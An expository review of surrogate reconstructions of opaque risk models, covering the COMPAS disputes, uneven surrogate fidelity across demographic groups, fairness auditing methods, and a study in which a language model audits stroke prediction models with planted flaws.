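The 2018 version of the paper said that ProPublica had assumed a linear relationship with age. The published version corrects this, noting that ProPublica had sorted people into three broad age bands. Bands can cause the same problem, even if the relationship with age is linear. If one band ran from 25 to 45, the conjectured score would be −1.86 for a 30-year-old and −2.28 for a 40-year-old, but the regression would treat them as the same age. If the Black defendants in that band were all 30 and the white defendants all 40, the difference of 0.42 would look like an effect of race.

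Rudin and colleagues also say that Stevenson and Slobogin used only linear models. Their regression was linear in form, but this is a poor objection to how it handled age. It had a separate term for each year of age, so it could fit a curve of any shape.

These examples show that ProPublica's race coefficient could be partly an age effect, but not how large that part is. To find out, Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the general score and used criminal record, with and without race, to predict the remainder. Including race reduced the RMSE of a linear model from 0.573 to 0.562, and that of their most accurate model, boosted trees, from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal record are accounted for.

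An improvement that small in prediction error is compatible with a noticeable racial gap. If two groups of equal size differ by d in score, and no other input predicts group membership, then leaving out race adds d²/4 to the mean squared error. For the linear model, 0.573² − 0.562² is about 0.0125, so d is about 0.22. For a defendant under 33, that is as much as the conjectured curve adds for being four years younger. If other inputs partly predict race, as they do in Broward County, the same change in error would imply a larger gap. Rudin and colleagues are justified in saying that a model can imitate COMPAS almost as well without race, but this does not rule out a gap large enough to matter to a defendant.

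### What the missing questionnaire does to each reconstruction

Rudin and colleagues think Tan and colleagues chose the right form of model, since the documentation also describes a sum of separate terms. But they object that an additive surrogate will use the inputs it has to make up for the ones it lacks. Suppose the formula adds 0.5 for being unemployed, and 60% of 20-year-olds in the data are unemployed but only 20% of 40-year-olds. A surrogate without employment data would add 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 to the difference in score between those ages, even if the formula's age term were the same for both. If 40% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants of the same age and record were unemployed, the surrogate's race term would be 0.10 higher for Black defendants.

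The surrogate's confidence intervals do not cover this kind of error. The objection applies equally to ProPublica's regression and to Stevenson and Slobogin's percentages. Stevenson and Slobogin acknowledge that age might have explained less if they could have included employment. But they argue that it makes little practical difference whether the formula uses age directly or through something like employment, since young people get much higher scores either way.

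That reply works for race too, but only against one of two claims that people often confuse. Missing inputs undermine the claim that the formula itself responds to race or to a close proxy for it. They don't refute the claim that Black defendants get higher scores than white defendants of the same age and with the same record. If unrecorded answers explain that gap, whether it is unfair depends on whether a court should count those answers. COMPAS includes a question about how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. Rudin and colleagues raise the possibility that COMPAS relies heavily on such questions, and say this could produce the kind of bias people want to avoid.

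Their own method avoids much of the problem because it uses the lowest score at each age instead of the average. But it requires that, at most ages, at least one person has the minimum score on every subscale. They could check this well for criminal involvement and only roughly for violence and noncompliance. They couldn't check it for the work and education subscale or the drug use subscale, because they have no items for either.

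The assumption could easily fail for young people. If no 20-year-old in the data had finished training and held a steady job, even the lowest score at 20 would include some vocational points. The curve would then start too high, and a formula that was linear in age could look nonlinear. Rudin and colleagues say that outsiders cannot verify their hypotheses. The curve also combines the effects of current age and age at first arrest, because it is based on people for whom the two are equal. It may not describe a 40-year-old who was first arrested at 18.

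The reconstructions conflict most visibly at ages 18 and 19, where Tan and colleagues' surrogate assigns low risk but the conjectured curve peaks. Tan and colleagues suggest that COMPAS may handle combinations of inputs poorly and lower the score of all very young people to compensate. They also note that only 3% of their sample was aged 18 to 20. Missing inputs could also explain the conflict, since if teenagers earn few points on the unrecorded subscales, their average score could be low even though the formula's age term is high. The public file lacks the data needed to distinguish between these explanations.

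### Replies from the developer and the commentators

*Harvard Data Science Review* published the article by Rudin and colleagues with six invited responses. Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes them as saying that the guide's formula was "a clearly informal description" and that transformations of variables were beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that COMPAS does transform age, as they had conjectured. That seems the natural reading, although Jackson and Mendoza don't state it outright in the quoted passage or confirm the shape of Rudin and colleagues' curve.

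To show that their curve had captured the whole effect of age, Rudin and colleagues predicted the rest of the score with and without age and found almost no difference. Northpointe objected that both versions still included age at first arrest, which is closely related to age. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none.

The other criticism was more damaging. COMPAS counts arrests, but Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, and a single arrest can produce several. When they redid the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship between criminal record and the general score. Their earlier conclusion that the score depends only weakly on criminal record may therefore be partly due to the wrong input. The wrong input may also partly explain why they had singled out some defendants' scores as suspiciously low,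 though it hardly explains the case of the man with 22 arrests and the lowest possible violence score.

The company added that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and scoring logic. Rudin and colleagues replied that this access does not extend to the person being scored. Brandon Garrett, a law professor, doubted that it helps judges either. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider COMPAS scores, partly because judges were free to disregard them. Garrett noted that when the formula is secret, the judge understands the score no better than the defence does.

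Other commentators questioned how much publishing the formula would achieve. In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova agreed that transparency is important but argued that a simple public formula is not enough. Scores inform decisions but don't make them, so people can know the formula without knowing whether it suits the decision. Sarah Desmarais, a psychologist, thought COMPAS was getting too much attention, given the many alternatives with fewer flaws.

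### What outsiders can conclude, and what a court has seen

The finding about age is the most secure because two different methods support it. A regression with a term for every year of age and a curve through the lowest scores have different weaknesses, but both show scores falling with age, most steeply among the young, and age weighing more in the violence score. We can also be fairly confident that the public file lacks important inputs. Beyond that, the evidence supports ProPublica's claim only as a description of who gets higher scores, and only to the extent that the racial gap remains after a finer adjustment for age. It does not establish whether the formula responds to race. Fitting a closer surrogate to the same file would not answer that question, because formulas that use the missing inputs differently can produce the same scores for the people in the file.

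The questionnaire answers would help a great deal in resolving the disagreement between the reconstructions, and the formula would resolve most of it. In 2020 Rudin and colleagues wrote that Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent. The known disclosure since then came through a lawsuit by people serving life sentences in New York for crimes they committed as children. The plaintiffs argued that the parole board relied on COMPAS without knowing how it treats youth. In February 2021 the court ordered Northpointe to hand over the regression models for both recidivism scores, along with the data it used to build and scale them.

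The plaintiffs chose Rudin as their expert. Northpointe objected that letting her see the material would threaten the company's existence. In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected the objection but required that the material stay confidential. Nobody may file the models publicly, and the lawyers and experts must return or destroy them when the case ends. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page on the case lists it as ongoing and says it was in mediation in May 2023. Rudin may know by now whether her age curve was right, but the court's orders bar her from telling anyone outside the case.

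## Surrogates that fit some groups of people worse than others

The reconstructions of COMPAS differed on how its formula treats Black and white defendants, but their fidelity figures were averages over everyone in the file. Average fidelity can be high even when a surrogate fits a small group very poorly. If a surrogate agrees with its teacher in 95% of cases, and all the disagreements fall in a group that makes up 10% of the cases, agreement within that group is only 50%. In general, if d is the overall disagreement rate and w is the group's share of the cases, agreement within the group can be as low as 1 − d/w. With the same 95% overall agreement, it could be zero for a group that makes up 5% of the cases.

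### Measuring the gap on four data sets

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how unevenly surrogates fit different groups in practice, using four data sets. They compared men and women in census records of who earns over $50,000 (48,842 people) and in data on deaths in intensive care (21,139 patients). They compared racial groups in data on whether law students passed the bar exam (20,427 students, five groups) and whether defendants reoffended (6,150 defendants, two groups, from the data behind the COMPAS dispute).

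For each data set, they trained two teachers, a neural network and a logistic regression. The logistic regression is already readable, which makes it easier to imitate. They trained each teacher on half the data and its surrogate on 30%, used another 10% for tuning, and measured fidelity on the remaining 10%. Neither the teacher nor the surrogate used the person's race or sex as an input.

They tried two global surrogates, an additive model and a shallow decision tree, and two local ones, LIME and SHAP. SHAP divides the teacher's output for one case into a contribution from each input. These contributions add up exactly to the output, so SHAP's gaps were zero by construction when it used every input. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer inputs, as people often do to keep an explanation short. LIME's gaps also grew when it used fewer inputs.

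Write F for overall fidelity, Fⱼ for fidelity in group j, and G for the number of groups. The study defines two subgroup gaps:

shortfall = F − (lowest Fⱼ)

difference between groups = [2 / (G(G−1))] Σ |Fⱼ − Fₖ|, summed over all pairs of groups

A reader who relies on the average misses the shortfall. The second measure is the typical difference between two groups. When there are only two groups, it is the difference between them. The table gives both measures for the neural network teachers in percentage points of agreement, with the shortfall first.

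| Data | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6.9 / 20.6 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 1.1 / 3.4 |
| Bar exam | 21.4 / 12.2 | 13.5 / 7.3 | 11.5 / 7.4 |
| Intensive care | 0.8 / 1.4 | 1.2 / 2.2 | 1.1 / 2.0 |
| Reoffending | 0.9 / 2.4 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.9 / 2.3 |

Balagopalan and colleagues summarise their findings as gaps of up to 7% between groups and fidelity up to 21% below average for disadvantaged groups. These figures seem to come from different measures. The 21% is LIME's shortfall in agreement on the bar-exam data, while the 7% matches LIME's 6.6-point difference in AUC on the same data, calculated using the teacher's answers in place of real outcomes. The largest difference in agreement between groups was 20.6 points, so the 7% understates the gap between groups.

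Much of LIME's 20.6-point gap may, however, come from the teacher predicting a high income more often for men than for women. With two groups, the shortfall equals the gap multiplied by the better-fitted group's share of the data. The 6.9-point shortfall is a third of the gap, and women make up about a third of the income data, so the surrogate fitted men worse. The teacher predicted a high income for roughly 25% of men and 9% of women, so a surrogate that always answered "no" would agree with it about 16 points more often on women. LIME's difference in AUC was only 3 points.

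Agreement rates can also hide a gap between groups when the teacher predicts the same outcome for most people. The intensive-care logistic regression predicted survival for 96% of patients, so almost any surrogate would agree with it most of the time. The decision tree's agreement differed by only 1.2 points between the sexes, but its AUC differed by 8.1 points. That was the largest AUC difference for any global surrogate, and more than twice the difference in the teacher's own AUC against real deaths.

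Among the global surrogates, the additive model's agreement with the teacher differed between groups by less than 1 point whenever the teacher was a logistic regression, which is itself additive. For the same teachers, the tree's agreement differed by up to 4.5 points.

The worst-fitted group varied across the 16 combinations of data, teacher and global surrogate. It was the majority in seven and the minority in six. In the other three, all from the bar-exam data, it was a racial group that was neither the majority nor the minority. An auditor who checks only the smallest group could easily miss the worst-fitted one.

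### Why the fit is uneven

One cause of uneven fit is that the teacher treats the groups differently and the surrogate is too simple to reproduce the difference. *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a teacher that answers yes when an input exceeds 6 in one group, which is 27% of the population, and 5 in the other. LIME drew a single boundary close to 5, the majority's cut-off.

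Minimising a surrogate's disagreements with its teacher can make it fit a minority worse without anyone intending it. Suppose the teacher uses a boundary of 5 for the majority, who are 73% of people, and 6 for the other 27%, and that 10% of each group lies between 5 and 6, spread evenly. Moving a single shared boundary up from 5 would fix errors for the minority and create errors for the majority at the same rate per person, so the best single boundary is 5. The surrogate then agrees with the teacher on everyone in the majority and on 90% of the minority, which gives an overall agreement of 97.3%.

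Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, tested LIME in simulations of this and three other possible causes. The biggest gaps arose when the link between an input and the outcome differed by group. When that difference was strong enough and the teacher was a neural network, agreement differed by 27.6 points between groups. The gap reached about 4.5 points when the teacher's training data left out part of one group's range, and 1.6 points when the teacher lacked an input that affected the outcome.

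The size of the group in the teacher's training data had little effect. When the teacher didn't use the group attribute, the neural network's gap was 0.19 points whether the disadvantaged group made up 5% or 50% of the training data. Results on real data were less consistent. In the income data, raising the share of men from 5% to 50% cut the gap from 3.8 to 1.4 points for one of the logistic regressions but barely changed it for one of the neural networks.

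One group can also get more errors because the input values that cause them are more common in that group. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reports this pattern in explanations that language models wrote about predictions. Some smaller models misdescribed certain values, and groups with more of those values got worse explanations. None of the 19 group differences in faithfulness came from the two most expensive models, mainly because they handled those values correctly. These explanations are text rather than surrogates, but a surrogate tree that handles part-time workers badly would likewise be less faithful for groups with more part-time workers.

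### Training surrogates to fit groups more evenly

Balagopalan and colleagues tried two remedies. For LIME, they fitted each local model once, then refitted it with more weight on the artificial cases it had got wrong. With a neural network teacher, this narrowed the AUC gaps on three of the four data sets, but not on the reoffending data. The improvement was statistically significant only for income, and only at a lenient threshold (p < 0.1). Gaps of 1 to 2 points remained in some cases.

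For the decision tree, repeating cases from the smaller groups until all groups were equally large didn't reliably reduce the gaps, and for the intensive-care logistic regression it widened them. If the surrogate's form prevents it from following the teacher in both groups, rebalancing mostly shifts error from one group to the other.

They also trained the teacher, the bar-exam network, to predict similar pass rates across races, which cut the tree's difference in agreement from 7.4 to 0.8 points. However, getting close to equal rates left the teacher predicting a pass for over 99% of students, which by itself makes agreement high. The tree's difference in AUC rose from 5.8 to 7.0 points.

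### How a surrogate distorts the teacher's disparity

Disparity here means the difference between two groups' average predictions or, for yes/no answers, between their rates of "yes". Dai and colleagues proposed that a surrogate "preserves" fairness if its disparity is close to the teacher's. Balagopalan and colleagues proved exactly when that happens. For each person, let e = g − h be the surrogate's output minus the teacher's, keeping the sign. The surrogate's average in a group is then the teacher's average plus the average of e. Subtracting group B from group A gives

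disparity of surrogate − disparity of teacher = (mean of e in A) − (mean of e in B)

This holds for any two models and any test inputs. The surrogate gives the right disparity if it errs by the same amount and in the same direction in both groups, however large the errors are.

Suppose the teacher flags 30% of group A and 20% of group B, and the groups are the same size. The surrogate flags 25% and 23%. Its mean signed errors are −5 and +3 points, so it reduces the apparent disparity from 10 points to 2. Overall agreement can still be 96%, because the two models need to disagree on only 5% of group A and 3% of group B to produce these rates.

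Reporting agreement by group would not expose this, since 95% and 97% both seem high. The direction of the errors matters, because the surrogate wrongly clears people in one group and wrongly flags people in the other. Agreement can also be low without affecting the disparity. If a surrogate wrongly flags 10% of group A and wrongly clears another 10%, agreement in that group falls to 80%, but the errors cancel.

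LIME's results on the income data come close to that second case. Its agreement differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but its mean signed error in predicted probability differed by only 0.8 points. The tree for the bar-exam network had a smaller difference in agreement, 7.4 points, but its signed errors differed by 4.9 points between racial groups on average, which makes it the worse surrogate for an auditor concerned with disparity.

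For yes/no answers, the distortion can't exceed the sum of the disagreement rates in groups A and B. *Model-to-Data Distillation for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) derives a similar limit for models that learn from linked records. With equal groups and 96% agreement, the limit is 8 points, which the example above reaches. With unequal groups, the limit is much looser. If a teacher flags 60% of a group that makes up a tenth of the cases and 10% of everyone else, a surrogate can erase the 50-point disparity by flagging 10% of both groups and still agree with the teacher 95% of the time.

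Two recent studies compared the disparities of real teachers and students, although neither set of students was readable and both were trained partly on real outcomes. In *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data*, Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) distilled large pretrained networks into boosted trees and small neural networks. Their fairness comparison covered 16 students across eight data sets, and all 16 had a smaller average disparity than the teacher. The largest drop was from 15.3 to 10.4 points. But the gap in error rates between groups grew for seven of the eight small-network students.

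In *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning*, Dey and Kumar (2026) produced a student that kept 99.5% of its teacher's accuracy on the income data. They warn that such averages can hide racial gaps in error rates that widen during distillation. An auditor can't just assume that surrogates understate unfairness and add a correction.

A company could also choose a surrogate because it makes an unfair model look fair. This practice is hard to detect from outside and, according to *Washing The Unwashable*, difficult to prevent.

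### The simulated admissions officer

Explanations that fit some groups worse than others might also lead to less accurate decisions about those groups. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who sees a prediction of whether an applicant will pass the bar, along with an explanation. They set the officer's chance of making a correct decision in the simulation.

| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
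|---|---|---|
| Prediction correct | 92.8% | 90% |
| Prediction wrong | 65.0% | 68% |

One study kept average fidelity at 85% and varied how far fidelity for men and women departed from that average, by up to 15 points. The gap in correct decisions between men and women grew with the fidelity gap. For 60,000 applicants a year, the study estimates that the unfairness of the explanations alone would cause over 200 wrong admissions or rejections.

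That is a small effect. If the model is right 90% of the time, the table implies that a good explanation raises the share of correct decisions by about 2.2 percentage points over a poor one. With fidelity of 100% for one sex and 70% for the other, that share would differ between the sexes by about 0.7 points. The direction of the result follows from the assumptions, because poor explanations are assumed to do harm whenever the model is right, which is most of the time. The researchers took the figures for good explanations from a study of people judging beer reviews, and chose the figures for poor explanations as reasonable guesses. They acknowledge that studies with real users are needed.

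### What an auditor can do

The simplest safeguard is to measure the teacher's disparity directly, either from past scores or by querying the teacher about people from each group. Dai and colleagues suggest penalising a surrogate during training if its disparity differs from the teacher's, and report promising results with LIME on COMPAS data. But calculating the penalty requires the teacher's disparity, so whoever trains the surrogate could publish that number instead.

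Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested what most helps an auditor measure disparity. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, then trained networks to estimate each classifier's disparity from between 4 and 100 queries. With reasonably large estimating networks, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Letting the auditor see inside the classifier reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. Disparity is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to estimate it.

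Direct measurement still has sampling error. To estimate the difference between rates of 30% and 20% to within 2 points with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about 3,550 randomly chosen people from each group. With 100 from each, the margin is about 12 points, so the auditor can't distinguish a 10-point disparity from none. More queries reduce this error, but an 8-point distortion in a surrogate stays at 8 points however many people the auditor runs through it. When queries are expensive, the method in *Audit Me If You Can* chooses them as the audit proceeds and gives an interval for the disparity instead of a single figure.

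Equal rates don't prove that a model applies the same criteria to everyone. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) describe two loan applicants who differ only in their group. Both get the loan, but the model counts debt more heavily against one of them. After surveying over 300 publications, they conclude that explanations fitted to a finished model cannot certify that its reasoning is fair. A surrogate may still help an auditor identify debt as a factor to check. The auditor can then vary the debt of otherwise identical applicants from each group and see how the teacher's output changes.

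Anyone who relies on a surrogate should report its fidelity by group, including the mean signed error and the number of test cases. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) recommends averaging each quality measure within each group and testing whether the difference between groups could be due to chance. A non-significant result is weak reassurance if the group is small. With 50 people and 90% agreement, the 95% interval is about 8 points either way. *KAISEN* (2026), which covers audits of clinical risk models, lists three explanations for a clean result, all of which produce the same printed output: there is no disparity, the audit looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small to tell.

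The auditor should also choose the test inputs independently of whoever built the surrogate. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025), student models generally agreed with their teacher models on familiar kinds of input but often diverged widely on unfamiliar ones, so a company that picks familiar inputs can truthfully report high fidelity. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) relies only on answers the auditor collected, because outsiders can't verify what a platform reports about itself.

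An independent auditor usually knows less about a company's customers than the company does. *P2NIA* (2025) proves that wrong assumptions about the population can bias a fairness estimate in proportion to the distance between the assumed population and the real one. Suppose a lender's model refuses 40% of renters and 10% of owners, and half of the applicants in one group rent. The true refusal rate for that group is 25%, but an auditor who assumes that 30% of them rent will estimate 19%. An auditor who can't find out the real share can at least repeat the calculation for several plausible shares to see how much the estimate changes.

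## Stroke prediction models with planted flaws, audited by a language model

Nobody has a full list of the faults in COMPAS or Lending Club's model, so nobody can say what share of them the surrogates revealed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting flaws in a model and asking an auditor who doesn't know what they are to find them. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) reports early experiments of this kind, on image classifiers that had learned to rely on the background. The explanations highlighted the background, but the people who saw them were unsure about the model and didn't reject it.

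Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted flaws in models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, audited these models and wrote the surrogates itself. It could examine each teacher only by submitting invented patients and reading the predictions.

### The teachers and their flaws

The data came from the International Stroke Trial, which tested aspirin and heparin on 19,435 patients in 36 countries between 1991 and 1996. Liu and Yang trained their models on the 11,749 patients who joined up to March 1995 and tested them on the 7,686 who joined later. The inputs were 25 facts recorded when a patient joined, such as age, blood pressure, level of consciousness and which functions the stroke had impaired. Half the models predicted death within six months, and the other half predicted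 death or dependence on other people at six months.

For each outcome there were four kinds of teacher: a logistic regression, an additive model with up to ten pair terms, a set of boosted decision trees and a neural network. All eight predicted about equally well, with AUCs from 0.789 to 0.794. Liu and Yang then made three copies of each and planted one flaw in each copy, which gave 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones. A flaw is an amount δ added to the teacher's log-odds f:

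flawed output = f(x) + δ(x)

In a subgroup flaw, δ is −1 for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women with hemianopia (loss of half the field of vision). If the clean model gives one of these women a 40% risk of death, the flawed copy gives her about 20%. Each planted subgroup contained 6% to 13% of the training patients.

A reversal makes a known risk factor work backwards:

δ(x) = −2 (f(x) − f(x_ref))

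Here x_ref is the same patient with that factor set to a reference value. Suppose the clean model gives a drowsy patient log-odds of 0.5 and would give −0.5 if he were alert. The difference is 1, so the flaw subtracts 2 and the copy gives −1.5. In the copy, drowsiness therefore lowers his log-odds by 1 instead of raising them by 1.

A step flaw adds or subtracts 1 from the log-odds of death for patients above some value of age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke. In one copy, the log-odds dropped by 1 for everyone over 78.

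### What the auditor handed in

Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, in separate sessions. Its only tool was a calculator that ran Astra's code and returned the teacher's log-odds for any list of patients. The prompt described the three kinds of problem but didn't mention that anyone had planted them. Liu and Yang hid the code that added the flaw, and afterwards they searched all 1,219 calls to the calculator and found no attempts to look inside it.

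Each reply contained a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships. The surrogate had the form

log-odds = b₀ + Σ bᵢxᵢ + Σ cⱼ max(xⱼ − kⱼ, 0) + Σ dᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

The terms in the middle sum are called hinges. A hinge of 0.05 × max(age − 70, 0) adds nothing up to age 70 and 0.5 at age 80. Each term in the last sum multiplies two inputs. Five of the eight planted subgroups combine two yes/no conditions, so a single product can express each of them exactly. The other three involve an age limit, three conditions, or both, and this form can only approximate them. The separate list of problems matters for these three because its entries can name any combination of conditions.

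A program scored everything, using rules that Liu and Yang had fixed before the first run. It measured fidelity as the R² between the surrogate's log-odds and the teacher's on the later patients. A subgroup report counted as finding the flaw if it gave a shift of −0.5 or lower and had a Jaccard index of at least 0.5. This index is the number of patients in both the planted and the reported group, divided by the number in either. If the planted group has 800 patients, the reported one has 1,000 and 700 are in both, the index is 700/1,100, or 0.64. A report of a reversal had to name the right factor, and a report of a step had to give the right input and sign and roughly the right cut-off.

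### Fidelity and length

For comparison, an analyst built a surrogate of the same form for every teacher, with curves for the three continuous inputs, one weight for each other input, and two terms for pairs of inputs. The table gives the average R² and the average absolute difference in log-odds between surrogate and teacher.

| Teacher | R², Astra | R², analyst | Difference, Astra | Difference, analyst |
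|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| Additive model | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.155 |
| Boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.141 | 0.209 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.269 | 0.302 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.126 | 0.186 |

The neural networks were the hardest models to imitate, though Liu and Yang had expected the tree models to be. A difference of 0.269 in log-odds turns a risk of 40% into 34% or 47%. Seeing a network's weights hardly helped. For the two clean networks, R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without.

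Astra's surrogates were also much longer than the analyst's. They had a median of 128 terms, about 25 of them products, and the longest had 347, while the analyst's had 42. With about three times as many terms, Astra's left 2.4% of the variation unexplained, compared with 4.1% for the analyst's. Liu and Yang say a person can test Astra's surrogates but not take them in at a glance. They expect a shorter surrogate to be less faithful, but they didn't ask Astra for one, so the size of that loss is unknown.

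Even eight terms may be too many for some readers. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed people a linear model of New York apartment prices that used either two or eight inputs, with its weights visible or hidden. The predictions were the same in every version. People were best at guessing the model's output when they saw two inputs and their weights. But in the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, those who saw the weights were less likely to correct the model's large errors on unusual apartments. In a later experiment, this difference almost disappeared when participants saw a note about what was odd about the apartment, which suggests that the weights had distracted people from the odd details.

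*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends publishing a complex surrogate together with short summaries, such as plots of single effects or a few extracted rules. The summaries would help a clinician faced with 128 terms, but each one simplifies the surrogate further and has its own fidelity gap.

### Why a high R² does not certify an audit

Suppose a surrogate matches its teacher perfectly, except that it leaves out a one-unit shift for 8% of patients. That is the size of the planted flaw for women with hemianopia. The squared error is 1 for those patients and 0 for everyone else, so it averages 0.08. If the teacher's log-odds have a variance of 2, which is an assumed value, then

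R² = 1 − 0.08/2 = 0.96

The surrogate's fidelity drops by only 0.04 and stays above 0.95, the average that Liu and Yang had set as their standard. Yet for some women it predicts a 40% risk where the teacher predicts 20%. The drop in fidelity is proportional to the group's size, so it would be 0.005 for a group making up 1% of the total.

A variance of 2 is a little high for these models. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derive a relation between AUC and the spread of the log-odds. For a well-calibrated model whose log-odds follow bell curves of equal width among patients with and without the outcome, it is

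AUC = Φ(σ/√2)

where σ is the standard deviation within each group and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.79 gives a variance of 1.3 within each group, and of 1.6 to 1.7 across all patients. The loss of R² would then be about 0.05 instead of 0.04.

In practice the loss can be even smaller, because fitting spreads part of the missing shift over the terms the surrogate has. Suppose half the patients are women and 16% of each sex have hemianopia. A surrogate with terms for sex and hemianopia, but not their product, will subtract 0.5 from the log-odds of everyone with hemianopia, including men, and 0.16 from those of all women. With a variance of 2, its R² falls by only 0.017. The reader sees two moderate effects, both wrong, and nothing to show that the teacher underrates women with hemianopia specifically.

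The analyst's surrogates had two pair terms, which combined age with unconsciousness and age with a severe type of stroke, so they couldn't represent any of the eight planted subgroups. Their R² was still at least 0.904 for every teacher.

### How many flaws the audit found

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so it is better to count flaws than runs. Astra found 23 of 24 flaws, with a 95% interval from 80% to 99%. It missed only the smallest reversal, of a factor that added 0.29 to the log-odds in the clean model. The other reversed effects ranged from 0.44 to 1.75.

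A script that used no language model found all 24 flaws. It searched for subgroups with up to three conditions, looked for the largest jump in each continuous input, and checked the direction of every factor on a list of established risk factors. The comparison favours the script because Liu and Yang wrote it knowing which flaws to expect and gave it the risk factors, whereas Astra had to supply the medical knowledge and devise its own search. But the script's result shows that the flaws were easy to find for anyone who knew what kinds to look for.

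### The other reported problems

Astra reported 1,132 problems, far more than Liu and Yang had planted. The program could check 1,089 of them against the teacher. To pass, a reported step or subgroup had to shift the log-odds by at least 0.25 on average, and a reported reversal had to name a factor whose average effect was backwards. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail, but 60% did. They then sorted the failures by whether the teacher showed the reported behaviour at all.

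| Kind of report | Checkable | Passed | Real, but small or only in some patients | Not found in the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 459 | 84 |
| Reversed direction | 113 | 22 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 491 | 164 |

Most of the failed reports therefore described something real, and 15% of all checkable reports described something that the program couldn't find. Liu and Yang chose these categories after seeing the results, so the exact split is less reliable than the 60% figure. Many of the small effects were steps in the predictions of the additive models and boosted trees, which produce steps by design. Astra listed about 20 problems per run for those two kinds of teacher, and 1.5 for the logistic regressions.

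Reports of a reversed direction were the least reliable. At least 21 of the 22 that passed a check described planted reversals, so at most one of the other 92 checkable reports was true of the teacher's average behaviour. A doctor told that a model had a risk factor backwards would have had good reason to doubt it unless the report had passed a check.

The order of the list helped when there was a serious flaw to find. Astra put the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But it also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. The first problem listed passed the check in 6 of those 21 runs, and in 11 the program couldn't find it in the teacher.

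Three quarters of the models in this experiment had a planted flaw, presumably a far higher share than among models used in hospitals. If only one model in ten had one, the same rates would mean that, per 100 models, the first item listed would be a serious flaw for about 9 and a lesser or false problem for about 79. Running the check on each first item would keep the 9 and reduce the 79 to about 22, raising the share of serious flaws from about 11% to 30%. The check takes very little to run because it needs only queries to the teacher, not patient outcomes.

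### Unexpected relationships in later patients

People also hope to learn new medical facts from these models. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, an earlier language model, the curves of an additive model of pneumonia deaths and had it point out effects that contradicted medical knowledge. Liu and Yang note that they did not test whether these effects held in new patients.

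Liu and Yang ran that test. From the eight clean models, Astra drew 601 relationships that were not on the list of established risk factors. Only 68 (11%) held in the later patients, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs assigned random directions. A relationship held if its effect had the stated direction and a 95% interval that excluded zero after adjustment for all 25 inputs.

A simple regression scan of the training data did better, with 28 of 101, but its shorter list contained only its strongest candidates. When Liu and Yang first filtered both lists on the training data, the rates were similar, at 33% for Astra and 30% for the scan. After duplicates were merged, 19 of Astra's relationships passed both tests, and the scan had also found 16 of those.

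A faithful surrogate also reproduces the chance patterns its teacher learned from the training data. This is useful to an auditor, but for someone looking for medical knowledge those patterns are errors, and a higher R² against the teacher does not remove them.

Comparing several models doesn't reliably remove them either. In *Computation, not weight access*, an earlier study with simulated patients, Liu and Yang (2026) trained three networks on resampled versions of the same data. All three learned an interaction between two laboratory values that wasn't in the rule used to generate the data.

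### Two audits of smaller networks

That earlier study mainly tested whether an auditor needs a network's weights. The networks predicted death after a brain haemorrhage, and most contained one planted relationship. With a calculator, Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. The 18 runs in which it could see only predictions, six of them on networks with nothing planted, went as well as those with access to the weights. A company could therefore allow this kind of audit without handing over its model file. Without a calculator, Astra did well on networks of 353 weights but found one kind of relationship in only one of three runs at 3,457 weights.

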